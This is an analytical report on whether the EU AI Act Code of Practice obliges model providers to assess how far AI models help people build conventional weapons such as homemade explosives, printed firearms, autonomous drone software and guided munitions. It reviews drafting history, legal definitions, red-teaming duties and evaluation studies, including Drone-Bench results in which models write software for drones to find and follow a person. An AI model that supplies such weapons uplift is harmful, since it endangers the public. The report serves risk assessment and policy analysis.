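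Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, but only for risks that have tiers. A signatory that uses other criteria for drones therefore does not have to make that estimate. It still needs a safety margin, which must allow for such things as improvements in capability after the assessment and users who get around the safeguards.

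Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe, in its Model Report to the AI Office, how it searched for risks of the five types, whether or not it found any. A report that covered only the four named risks would therefore be incomplete.

The Measure requires any information relevant to understanding the results. This should include serious candidates that the signatory rejected and its reasons for rejecting them, but the Measure does not expressly require a list of them. A signatory could plausibly describe its method in general terms and never mention drones. The AI Office could then ask for more, because Measure 10.1 obliges signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. The public has less access, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary needs only a high-level description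 of the results.

### Testing for risks that nobody has identified

This order of work is circular. Testing a model would give the best evidence of whether it can write software for a pilotless drone, but the duty to test under Measure 3.2 concerns "the systemic risk", meaning one that the signatory has already identified. The Measure does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but its purpose is to improve understanding of that same risk. An evaluator exploring a model's cyber capabilities may happen to find that it is good at flight control, but the Measure does not oblige anyone to look for that ability.

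Appendix 3, which contains the detailed rules on evaluations, does not require a general test for new systemic risks either. Its provisions on rigour, drawing out capabilities, staff and outside evaluators all specify how to carry out the evaluations in Measure 3.2, and several refer expressly to the systemic risk under assessment.

Earlier drafts went further. Sub-Measure 10.7 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to ensure "significant amounts of exploratory work", such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find flaws. Signatories also had to "strive to identify new risks and emerging capabilities" by these methods. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept a duty to do exploratory work. It proposed, as a possible performance indicator, that companies other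 than small and medium-sized ones spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research.

The drafters removed that percentage from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) because companies could game it too easily. The third draft still had a separate Measure on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming, which required signatories not to restrict themselves to known capabilities where this was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The final Code has no such Measure, and its open-ended testing is part of evaluating risks that the signatory has already identified.

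Other provisions partly make up for this. The "relevant information about the model" that a signatory uses to compile its list includes any test results it already has, even if the tests weren't designed with weapons in mind. Under Measure 1.2, it must also run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life and broaden or deepen its assessment in response to the results. The signatory may also need to repeat the five elements of risk analysis, which include evaluation, so an unexpected finding in one round can become a candidate risk in the next.

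The Act provides the best argument against testing only for risks a provider has already identified. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and such limited testing would hardly serve the first of those aims. The Code's recital on interpretation supports this reading, since it calls for every Measure to be read in light of its purpose. A signatory that has listed drone software as a candidate risk, but does not know whether its model can write it, should probably run at least a quick test before rejecting the risk. The Code does not say this explicitly, however, and a signatory that relied on existing evidence and expert opinion could claim to have followed the three steps.

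### How the duty to look further became firmer

The duty to search for further risks was much weaker when drafting began. The table compares the four published versions.

| Version | Named risks | Further risks | Weapons entry among the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Signatories "may identify" them | "weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Signatories "commit to considering" a list of them, but elsewhere are only "invited to draw from" it | "other weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" |
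| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Signatories "shall additionally select" those that are reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Four | Signatories "will identify" them through a set process | Same as the third draft |

The first draft named six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. It left any others to the signatory's discretion, so a signatory could have ignored bombs and firearms.

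The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider its list of additional risks, which included harm from a model's control of physical systems and large-scale effects on public security. It said that signatories committed to considering the list, but Commitment 7, which governed risk identification, only invited them to draw on it. Signatories did commit to using a separate set of considerations as a basis for including further risks, such as whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk and whether existing work had shown that aspects of it could be assessed.

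Those two considerations would have made it easier to leave conventional weapons out. The second draft listed the G7 code of conduct among the relevant frameworks, and that code discusses weapons under the heading of CBRN risks. The drafters removed the considerations from the third draft, saying that they might change over time and depend on each signatory's circumstances. Under the final Code, a signatory cannot drop a risk from its list simply because international documents don't mention it.

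The third draft required signatories to assess further systemic risks under certain conditions. Under Measure II.3.1, a signatory had to select another systemic risk for further assessment if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The appendix on these risks was worded less strictly. Its heading was "Other types of risks for potential consideration", and the drafters' note on it referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The duty's weakness was that it set no procedure for identifying further risks and left signatories to consult the appendix "as appropriate", so a signatory that made little effort to look for risks might foresee few of them.

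The final Code removes the condition. A signatory must compile a list of risks whether or not it foresees any, and a risk qualifies for the list if it could be systemic. The appendix heading also no longer includes the words "potential consideration".

As the drafters cut the list of named risks from six to four, they strengthened the duty to look for others. They seem to have linked the two changes, since they explained in a note in the third draft that leaving room for additional risks "avoids locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks". They also emphasised that some of the dropped risks were serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as those on data protection and digital services, dealt with them better.

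Measure 2.1 has no exception for risks that other laws cover, so existing regulation of firearms and explosives is a poor reason to leave conventional weapons out of the search for risks. It may be a fair reason for not naming them in Appendix 1.4. The signatory can also take it into account when estimating the risk, since a ban on possessing a weapon may reduce the probability of harm.

### What companies and civil society objected to

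The third draft records a good deal of criticism, most of it about the second draft, which had received 336 survey responses. Many stakeholders, particularly providers, complained that the second draft's rules on assessing a company's own safety framework would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety, and the drafters cut these rules back. Others said that tiers might not suit every risk, so the drafters made them optional for risks outside the named list. The flexibility that Measure 4.1 now allows for drones or explosives comes from this change.

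Stakeholders also wanted the scope and process of risk identification to be clearer. The drafters did not record in their notes whether this request came from companies, civil society groups or both. Companies may have wanted to know where their duty ended, while civil society groups may have wanted to make sure that companies could not avoid it. The drafters said their answer balanced guidance for signatories with a process that remained "practical and feasible".

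According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders were taking part in the process. They could comment on the third draft in writing until 30 March 2025, and the chairs planned more workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on the models. Unlike the second and third drafts, the final Code has no notes explaining the changes, so it is hard to tell which objections led the drafters to replace the conditional duty with a mandatory search. Those who wanted discrimination restored to the named risks did not succeed, but every signatory must now consider risks to fundamental rights. The same change helps bring conventional weapons into consideration, although nothing in the drafters' notes suggests that they had weapons in mind.

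### Two readings of "other such weapon"

In the first draft, the weapons entry in Appendix 1.3 listed CBRN capabilities "and weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". This wording did not limit the kind of weapon, so it would cover help with acquiring a rifle. The drafters added the word "other" in the second draft, which made it even clearer that the entry extended to weapons outside the CBRN category. They added "such" in the third draft, and the final Code kept the phrase unchanged.

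On the narrow reading, "such" refers back to CBRN, and the entry covers only weapons that resemble CBRN weapons, presumably in their capacity to kill large numbers of people. This would exclude a 3D-printed pistol but might include a swarm of several hundred armed drones. An even stricter reading would limit the entry to CBRN weapons themselves, but this makes the word "other" almost redundant, because the entry already mentions CBRN capabilities.

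On the wide reading, "such" modifies "capabilities". CBRN capabilities are then one example of weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities, and the entry covers all the others, whatever the weapon. Ordinary English allows this reading, since a ban on "dogs and other such household pets" would cover cats even though cats are not much like dogs.

The drafting history gives some support to the narrow reading. The drafters had no need to add to "other weapon" if they wanted to cover every weapon, because it already did. They also made a similar change to the definition of the named CBRN risk in the same draft. The second draft's definition referred to lower barriers to acquiring and using "weapons", and the third draft changed this to "such weapons", which in that sentence can only mean CBRN weapons. The drafters seem to have been tightening loose references to weapons.

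But the drafters did not announce any narrowing of the list of sources. In their note on the changes, they wrote only that they had refined it and added descriptions and examples for clarification. Elsewhere they explained what they had removed, so their silence here is slight evidence against a deliberate cut. The wide reading also fits the list's purpose, which is to help signatories notice things that may give rise to a systemic risk. A signatory loses little by considering a source that turns out not to matter. Under the Code's rule for doubtful cases, signatories should also read the entry in light of the probability and severity of harm, which is a reason to include at least those conventional weapons that could cause many deaths.

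The drafts are limited evidence of what the final text means, because they never bound anyone and companies signed only the final version. They are good evidence that a word was added, but weaker evidence of why. Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the work on the safety and security rules, with comments from hundreds of participants, and they may not all have understood "such" in the same way. In the second draft, the chairs also warned against reading too much into unchanged text, since they might not have reached it yet. The fact that the phrase stayed in from March to July 2025 is therefore only slight evidence that anyone had considered its scope and was content with it.

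The history of the wording shows that the narrow reading has some basis beyond its convenience to companies that would rather not test for conventional weapons. But it does not rule out the wide reading, which is better supported by grammar and purpose. Both readings can include weapons that could kill on a large scale, so the choice between them matters mainly for firearms, small bombs and single drones.

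Even for those, the narrow reading does not excuse a signatory from the search, because the list of sources is non-exhaustive and the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 apply whatever "such" means. But a signatory that never considered whether its model helps people acquire firearms could defend the omission more easily on the narrow reading, because it would have overlooked a source that it should perhaps have thought of for itself, rather than one that the Code lists.

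The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, because the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the text in line with that guidance. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code.

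## Whether conventional weapons uplift meets the legal definition of systemic risk

After a signatory lists homemade explosives, 3D-printed firearms, software for pilotless drones and guided munitions as candidate risks, it must decide whether any of them is systemic. A systemic risk must have all three essential characteristics: it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and have an impact that can spread at scale. The four cases differ most on the first, which depends largely on how much help older models and public sources already give.

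### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

On the strictest reading that Hacker and colleagues consider, a risk is systemic only if its whole category, such as bomb attacks, is absent from less advanced models. This would rule out all four cases, since even old chatbots could write something about guns and explosives. But it would also rule out cyber offence and probably CBRN attacks, both of which the Code treats as systemic, so it can hardly be the right reading for signatories.

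The loosest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if many other models have it too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to be this open, but they don't think the current text allows it, partly because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and computing power. They conclude that the text requires the risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm taken together, to be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

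Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code fits awkwardly with this comparative reading, because it lists "capability-dependent" among the contributing characteristics, which a systemic risk need not have. If every systemic risk had to be greater at the frontier, this entry would add very little. Perhaps the drafters meant it to cover risks that grow steadily with capability, while "specific" requires a marked gap between the most advanced models and the rest. The wording of the named risks, however, supports the comparative reading, because "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" is a matter of degree.

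The comparison should include public sources as well as older models, because no model adds much to the risk if a library book gives the same help. It should not include rival frontier models, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models as a group. A signatory therefore can't dismiss a risk by arguing that its competitors' best models would help a bomber just as much.

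The baseline also changes as ordinary models improve. Suppose a frontier model's help with some weapon would cause ten deaths a year, and an ordinary model's help would cause two. The gap is large, so the risk is specific. If ordinary models improve until their help would cause nine, the gap almost disappears and the risk may no longer be specific, although the public is in more danger than before. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar "moving target problem" for whole models. This result makes some sense, because restricting frontier models does little good once people can get the same help elsewhere.

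General benchmarks can show which models are the most advanced, but not whether a particular risk is specific to those models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes combining results from a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. A signatory would still need to know whether models that score higher on that measure give better help with a given weapon.

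### Specificity in the four cases

Printed firearms fit the definition least well. Enthusiasts have shared designs and building guides online since 2013, so someone with a printer needs little help from any model. A frontier model may be easier to question than a forum, but an older model could probably answer most of the same questions. This would change if advanced models could invent firearms much easier to make than existing designs.

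Instructions for homemade explosives have also circulated for decades, but some are wrong and some mainly endanger the person who follows them. A beginner may therefore have plenty of information but no way to tell which of it is good, or why an attempt failed. If the most advanced models are much better than their predecessors at this kind of guidance, the risk can be specific to those models even though the information is old.

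The case for drone software is stronger. Free programs already keep a drone stable and guide it along a route, and free image-recognition software is easy to find. Combining these parts into something that works reliably without a pilot is harder, because it takes a long stretch of programming and debugging. The most advanced models are far better at such work than models from a few years ago. But if someone published a complete package that beginners could use, much of that advantage would disappear.

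Designing a guided munition requires knowledge of several branches of engineering, and a search engine is a poor substitute for a team of engineers. Advanced models therefore seem likely to help with the design much more than ordinary models do. But the legal comparison concerns the level of risk, and better design advice may hardly raise that level if almost nobody who wants the weapon can manufacture it.

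A model may also help a little at many stages. Qureshi and colleagues, writing about biological weapons, cite a mathematical argument that making several steps of an attack easier raises the chance of success. They use it to counter the view that a tool must affect the whole chain on its own. Suppose a weapons project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If an advanced model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6^5), or two and a half times as often. A signatory that compared models on only one step would see a gain of ten percentage points and might wrongly conclude that the risk had barely changed.

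### Impact on the Union market

Article 3(65) mentions harm to safety and public security only as a cause of "significant impact on the Union market". Hacker and colleagues describe a narrow reading, in which only economic effects count, and a broader one, in which the market includes its surrounding legal order, such as fundamental rights. They prefer the broader reading but admit that the wording isn't conclusive.

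The choice matters less for weapons than for discrimination, because the EU already regulates privately owned weapons as part of its internal market. It adopted the first Firearms Directive in 1991, when member states were preparing to remove border checks between them and needed common rules on who could acquire a gun. After the EU tightened these rules in 2017, the Czech Republic argued in court that their real aim was to fight crime and terrorism, for which the EU had no power to harmonise national law. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2019. Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that can be misused to make bombs, also rests on the EU's internal-market power. It restricts the public's access to some of these chemicals and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.

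These laws help show how weapons uplift could affect the market. If bombings by amateurs became more common, some governments would probably restrict more chemicals than others, and a company selling fertiliser or cleaning products across the EU would face different rules in each country. Drone attacks could affect the drone trade in the same way. They could also close airports, which is an economic impact under any interpretation. However, the laws don't show how large the effect must be, and EU regulation of a product doesn't prove that one model's advice about it significantly affects the market.

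The Act gives no figure for "significant". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, from its 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares national rules, offers a rough test that draws on financial regulation. One of its criteria is whether a risk could disrupt a whole sector. Repeated attacks on airports would meet that criterion, unlike a single shooting. The test has no legal force in the EU, but it shows the kind of consequence a signatory should look for.

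### What counts as public security

The Court of Justice has interpreted "public security" mainly in cases where member states wanted to restrict free movement. The concept covers both internal and external security. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), which concerned the expulsion of a man convicted of drug dealing, the Court held that organised drug trafficking could fall within the concept if it was intense enough to threaten the "calm and physical security of the population". The test was especially strict because the man had lived in Germany for a long time and EU law protected him against expulsion. Article 3(65) doesn't take away anyone's rights in this way, so a threat that passed the test in *Tsakouridis* should also count under the Act.

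A series of bombings or drone attacks would clearly threaten public security, whether or not the attackers had a political motive. The Act's definition of law enforcement also supports including ordinary crime, since it mentions threats to public security together with the prevention of criminal offences. A local gang with a few printed pistols would be a more doubtful case. But Article 3(65) lists "safety" as a separate interest, and shootings plainly affect it, so it matters little whether they also threaten public security. In the gang's case, the scale of the impact on the market is a more serious obstacle to finding a systemic risk.

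### Spreading across the value chain

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann includes fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, in the value chain. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread covered by the Act as "vertical", from the model down into the products others build with it.

A model's ability to help with weapons can spread in this way. If a model gives useful advice on explosives, a tutoring app or coding assistant built on it may do the same unless someone adds a safeguard. Fine-tuners may also weaken the original provider's safeguards.

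The Code requires that the impact spread, which is harder to show for conventional weapons. A bomb's damage is local and doesn't pass from one software company to the next. The same is true of a nerve agent, yet the Code treats CBRN attacks as systemic. Harm must therefore count as spreading if it can recur in many places because many products and users rely on the same model.

All four cases probably meet the condition on this reading, and so would most other forms of misuse. The cases differ in how easily the results spread. Once a model has written working drone software, people can copy the software without using the model again. Design files for a firearm or a munition are just as easy to copy, but each new owner must still build the weapon. Advice on explosives may need adapting to each person's materials and mistakes, so its spread depends more on continued access to the model.

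### The six contributing characteristics

The contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2.2 are most useful when an essential characteristic is in doubt. The table gives a rough estimate for each case.

| Characteristic | Homemade explosives | 3D-printed firearms | Drone software | Guided munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Probably | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, as few users could build one |
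| Outpaces countermeasures | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
| Sets off other harms | If the target is infrastructure | Rarely | If the target is infrastructure | If the target is infrastructure |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few people can do disproportionate damage | Yes | To a lesser extent | Yes | Yes |

Deaths are permanent whatever the weapon, so irreversibility doesn't help to separate the cases. Disproportionate damage is more helpful, because one person with a large bomb can kill far more people than one person with a printed pistol. Even a few additional bombers could therefore have a significant impact, so a signatory shouldn't rule out explosives as a systemic risk merely because very few of its users want to hurt anyone.

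Speed is most worrying when an attacker has the materials and lacks only one piece of advice, because the provider may have no time to respond. In most other cases, the physical work slows the attacker down, as with drones.

Whether an attack causes a chain reaction depends on its target. An attack on an electricity substation could interrupt hospitals, trains and payments, and the damage from several attacks at once would be much harder to repair than the damage from one. This supports treating drone software as a systemic risk if it could make coordinated attacks on infrastructure much easier. The argument is weaker for guided munitions if only a handful of groups could produce them.

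### The exclusion for military uses

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties concern models. This counts against a signatory who might object that weapons are a military matter and so fall outside the Act. Paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article, which deal with research, refer to "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the legislators would have mentioned models in Article 2(3) if they had meant to exclude them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) also analyses systems and models separately when asking whether the Act covers AI that a company uses only in-house.

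Criminal misuse isn't a military purpose either. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exclusion on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own security and defence, and that public international law governs lethal force in military activities. Neither reason applies to someone who makes a bomb in a garage. Under the same recital, the Act still covers systems with both military and civilian purposes, and military systems later used for public security.

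*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives another reason for the exclusion, which is that rules on lethal autonomous weapons should be international and not merely regional. It adds that the Act may still have some effect on defence. Even on this view, there is no reason to exempt a public chatbot that helps a private person build such a weapon.

One open question is whether Article 55 applies to a provider that supplies a general-purpose model only to armed forces. Read literally, Article 2(3) excludes the military systems built on that model but leaves the provider's duties under Article 55 in place. That would be an odd result, because a model can't do anything until someone builds it into a system. A court might extend the exclusion to such a model, but this would not exempt a signatory that also sells its model to the public.

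The recital suggests that a signatory assessing a model sold to everyone need not count harm from lawful military use, since it leaves military use of a civilian system to other law. The signatory should still count the risk that criminals or terrorists will get the same help. An armed group that controls territory is harder to classify. It might claim a military purpose, and the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", but the recital's reasons concern states' defence policy.

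Experts also disagree about where civilian use begins. In Besliu (2026), *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius argues that the Act doesn't explicitly address systems with both military and civilian uses. Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, holds that even brief civilian use brings a military system within the Act. Their disagreement concerns AI systems, but it could affect how a signatory treats advice about guided munitions, since the same advice might help an arms manufacturer or a militia.

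The first sentence of Article 2(3) gives providers a weak argument that preventing terrorism is a matter for governments. It protects the member states' powers over national security and isn't limited to AI systems, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court of Justice gave terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. But a duty to assess one's own product takes no power away from a government, and in the same judgment the Court applied EU law to national rules that made telecoms companies keep data for national security reasons.

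### Limiting the duties to the frontier

The Code's chairs wanted to limit the range of risks as well as the number of providers. In their statement, they asked the European Commission to issue enforcement priorities under which the duties would apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also suggested capability-based thresholds and a quick procedure for providers to contest their classification.

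A signatory could cite this statement as evidence that the drafters never wanted companies to study every kind of weapon. It is reasonable evidence of how the chairs understood "specific", but it isn't part of the Code, and a request to the Commission doesn't bind the Commission. The request also concerns which models have a capability, whatever the weapon. It would exclude advice on explosives that any older model can give, and would do the same for chemical weapons if the Code didn't name that risk. The statement wouldn't exclude drone software that only the most advanced models can write.

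If the Commission adopted the chairs' proposal, signatories could more easily reject printed firearms as a systemic risk, but they would find it harder to avoid comparing their models with older ones. Without that comparison, a company could hardly claim to know that less advanced models already posed the risk.

### Proportionality and precaution

Under one of the Code's recitals, systemic risk assessment should be proportionate to the risks. A provider might argue that investigating every weapon is excessive, especially when the specialists it needs are scarce and cyberattacks or biological weapons seem more urgent.

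Proportionality is a good argument for a short analysis of the weaker candidates. The recital applies the principle to the "degree of scrutiny", in particular the detail of documents and reports, so it mainly concerns how much work a signatory does on a risk. Another recital allows a process below the state of the art if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For printed firearms, a careful comparison with existing designs and older models might be enough. But proportionality is a poor reason for doing no analysis, since a signatory can't know how much scrutiny a risk deserves before looking at it.

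The Code's precautionary principle strengthens the case for investigating whether conventional weapons uplift is a systemic risk. The principle is particularly relevant when scientific data on a risk are missing or too poor for a complete assessment, as they may well be for a new model's help with munitions. A lack of published experiments is therefore not evidence that the risk is small. The Code's rule of purposive interpretation, which is meant to keep the Code effective as AI develops, also supports investigating it.

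Neither principle can turn every imaginable danger into a systemic risk. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk. That case concerned public authorities, not private companies, but a similar limit makes sense here. Evidence that models are rapidly getting better at flight control would be a sound reason for precaution, but the mere possibility of a future model designing a missile would not. The purposive reading is limited too, because it serves the assessment of systemic risks, and a risk must still meet the definition to count as systemic.

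### Critics of the definition

Some scholars doubt that the definition can settle cases like these. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act stands in for uncertainty about general-purpose models and doesn't define a clear set of dangers. Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it measures the most advanced models against the most advanced models. Carey adds that the thresholds don't indicate which risks the law is meant to prevent.

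The vagueness gives companies considerable power. Carey expects providers to concentrate on risks that they can measure and model technically, because they have most of the relevant expertise. Carey made this criticism when the Code was still in draft. The final text has a more definite procedure for finding risks, but it still leaves the first decision to the provider.

The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, which summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, reports his related worry that the definition uses unclear and repetitive terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". A provider might exploit this vagueness by admitting that a risk is serious while denying that it is systemic. That argument would be easy to make about bombs and guns, which were familiar dangers long before AI.

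Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the Act, takes a milder view in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). Winter thinks many of the most important provisions on frontier AI can reasonably be read in more than one way, and that lawyers should say exactly where the uncertainty lies.

That approach suits conventional weapons well. The law is unclear about how large the gap between models must be and how much impact is "significant", but it is much clearer that a very large gap together with many likely deaths would be enough, and that help freely available elsewhere would not. Weapons uplift is also easier to measure than many threats to democracy or fundamental rights. For example, testers can check in a simulator whether flight software works. A signatory can therefore resolve some of the uncertainty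 by gathering facts, even if the legal terms remain vague.

### What each case requires

All four risks could be systemic, so a signatory should analyse each one before deciding whether it must identify that risk as systemic. The answer depends on different facts for each risk.

For homemade explosives, the signatory must consider how much better its model is than older models and public instructions at guiding a beginner to a working device. It should also consider whether the model lets a more skilled person cause much greater damage. The signatory must identify the risk if the improvement is large enough to make attacks with many victims significantly more likely, but not if the model merely repeats information that has been available for decades.

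For 3D-printed firearms, the signatory must consider whether its model adds anything important to the designs and advice already online. If it does not, the signatory can probably reject this risk. The signatory would have to identify the risk if the model could make firearms so much easier to produce that many more people could arm themselves, with effects on safety or trade in several member states. A slightly more convenient guide to an existing design would not be enough.

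For **pilotless drone software**, the signatory must consider whether its model can write, test and correct a complete program that works on drones people can buy. If people without specialist training succeed with the most advanced models but usually fail with older models and free software, a few attackers could threaten crowds, airports or power supplies, and the signatory would have to identify the risk. Advances in general programming ability are more likely to change the answer from one model to the next in this case than in any other.

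For guided munitions, the signatory must consider organised groups with money and workshops as well as lone beginners. A model's good score on engineering questions would not be enough to show a systemic risk. The signatory would have to identify one if the model removed the main obstacle for groups that could already manufacture the parts, and if neither older models nor hired engineers could easily have done the same. If manufacture remained the main obstacle, the signatory could reject the risk for now, but would need to reconsider if models became able to solve production problems.

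## Experiments and benchmarks on AI help with explosives, drones and other arms

Measurement can partly answer whether a frontier model gives much more help with a weapon than older models and public sources do. Studies with robot dogs, hobby rockets and camera drones provide some evidence on the skills needed for drone software, and a little on guided munitions. None of them involves a weapon, and they provide hardly any evidence on homemade explosives or 3D-printed firearms.

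### People working with and without a model

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience with robots, into two teams of four. The teams spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Both teams could search the internet, but only one could use Claude.

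The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to write software that let the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball and push it around, but not bring it back.

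Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the online information about them was wrong. It misled the team without Claude into giving up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint. A beginner with unreliable instructions for explosives is in a similar position, though the analogy is limited because someone who makes a mistake with a robot can try again.

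The team without Claude was quicker in other tasks. Once it had a video connection, it wrote its steering program faster, although the program was awkward to use because it showed occasional still images instead of live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

Random assignment makes this an uplift study, but a very small one. Because people worked in teams, it compares only one team with another, and a single member who was good at networking could explain much of the gap. The hint probably made the measured uplift too small. On the other hand, all eight participants used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people who are less used to AI. The main limitation for the legal definition is that no third team had an older model, so the experiment measured uplift compared with using the internet but not compared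 with using less advanced models.

In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second round that partly supplied that comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of the same tasks on its own. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took less than ten minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, which the 2025 team had used, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

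Here the task stays the same while the model changes, as the legal comparison requires. But Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's best model in August 2025, so the result compares two generations of frontier models rather than a frontier model with an ordinary one. It also covers only what the models can do alone. People working with Opus 4.1 did finish these tasks, so the newer model might mainly help them finish faster.

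Opus 4.7 still failed to push the ball home with enough control, although a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this. The tasks did not include low-level control of the robot's movements, which is harder. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling rather than a special effort on robotics. A signatory therefore can't assume that its model is bad at controlling hardware just because nobody trained it for that.

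### Rocket design

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested whether models could design high-powered hobby rockets, the kind that university teams fly in competitions. The models chose a motor and materials from lists of commercial products and set the rocket's dimensions, and a flight simulator scored the result. For comparison, one person with several years' experience of such competitions did the same tasks with the same software.

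The first task was to reach a set altitude, which accounted for half the score. The rest depended on cost, strength, sideways drift and a gentle landing. Claude 3.7 had the highest average score, 62.14 out of 100. The models' first designs were generally better than the human's, which scored 44.27, but the human learned faster from the simulator's feedback and reached 76.57 on the fifth attempt. Claude 3.7 levelled off at 75.73 even with 30 attempts.

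The gap was much larger in the second task, landing near a chosen point. The human scored 91.60 points and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 71.78. Accuracy was worth up to 75 of the 100 points, and those points fell in proportion to the size of the miss. Since the target was about 5.65 kilometres away, o1's best score could reflect a miss of up to about 2.1 kilometres.

Simonds then trained a small model of seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to improve a model's score on a task. It landed within 12 metres of the target, beating both the larger models and the human. This result counts against calling the ability specific to the most advanced models, because a model of that size would normally be far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But a novice could not do the training, which requires knowing how to set up the simulator and the scoring,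 and someone with that much skill might do just as well with ordinary optimisation software.

The experiment is weak evidence about guided munitions. The rockets had no guidance, the motors were ready-made, and nobody built anything. The human "expert" was a single person. The larger models' lower scores should not reassure a signatory in late 2026 either, because those models are now several generations old.

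### Software for camera drones

The strongest evidence concerns drones. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes a benchmark called Drone-Bench, in which models write software that makes a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, created the benchmark in consultation with Anthropic and ran all the tests itself. The drones were consumer products, priced at about $100 according to OODA Loop's news brief *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*.

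The benchmark divides the job into five parts: building a map of the office from video, working out where the drone is on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. Andon Labs reproduced each part in simulation to test many models quickly. As a baseline, its staff wrote solutions with the help of coding agents and showed that these worked together on a real drone. A model passes a part if it does at least as well as this baseline.

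That baseline is unusual because it already includes AI. The staff were AI experts, though not full-time roboticists, so a model that passes can do alone what such people could do with good tools. The result doesn't show how much a novice gains from AI or how well a person would do without it.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally did better on every part. Fable 5 did best and passed four of the five parts, but the best score for building the map was only about 47% of the baseline. On a real drone, Fable 5's software recognised and followed a person better than the baseline did. But it could not fly the drone from room to room because errors in the map carried over into the later stages, and it once flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

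Anthropic and Andon Labs warned that the map was the one missing piece and that the complete task would "suddenly be within reach" once a model could build it. Soon afterwards, on 21 September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had outperformed the AI-assisted baseline on all five parts of the benchmark, which Andon Labs had introduced only that summer.

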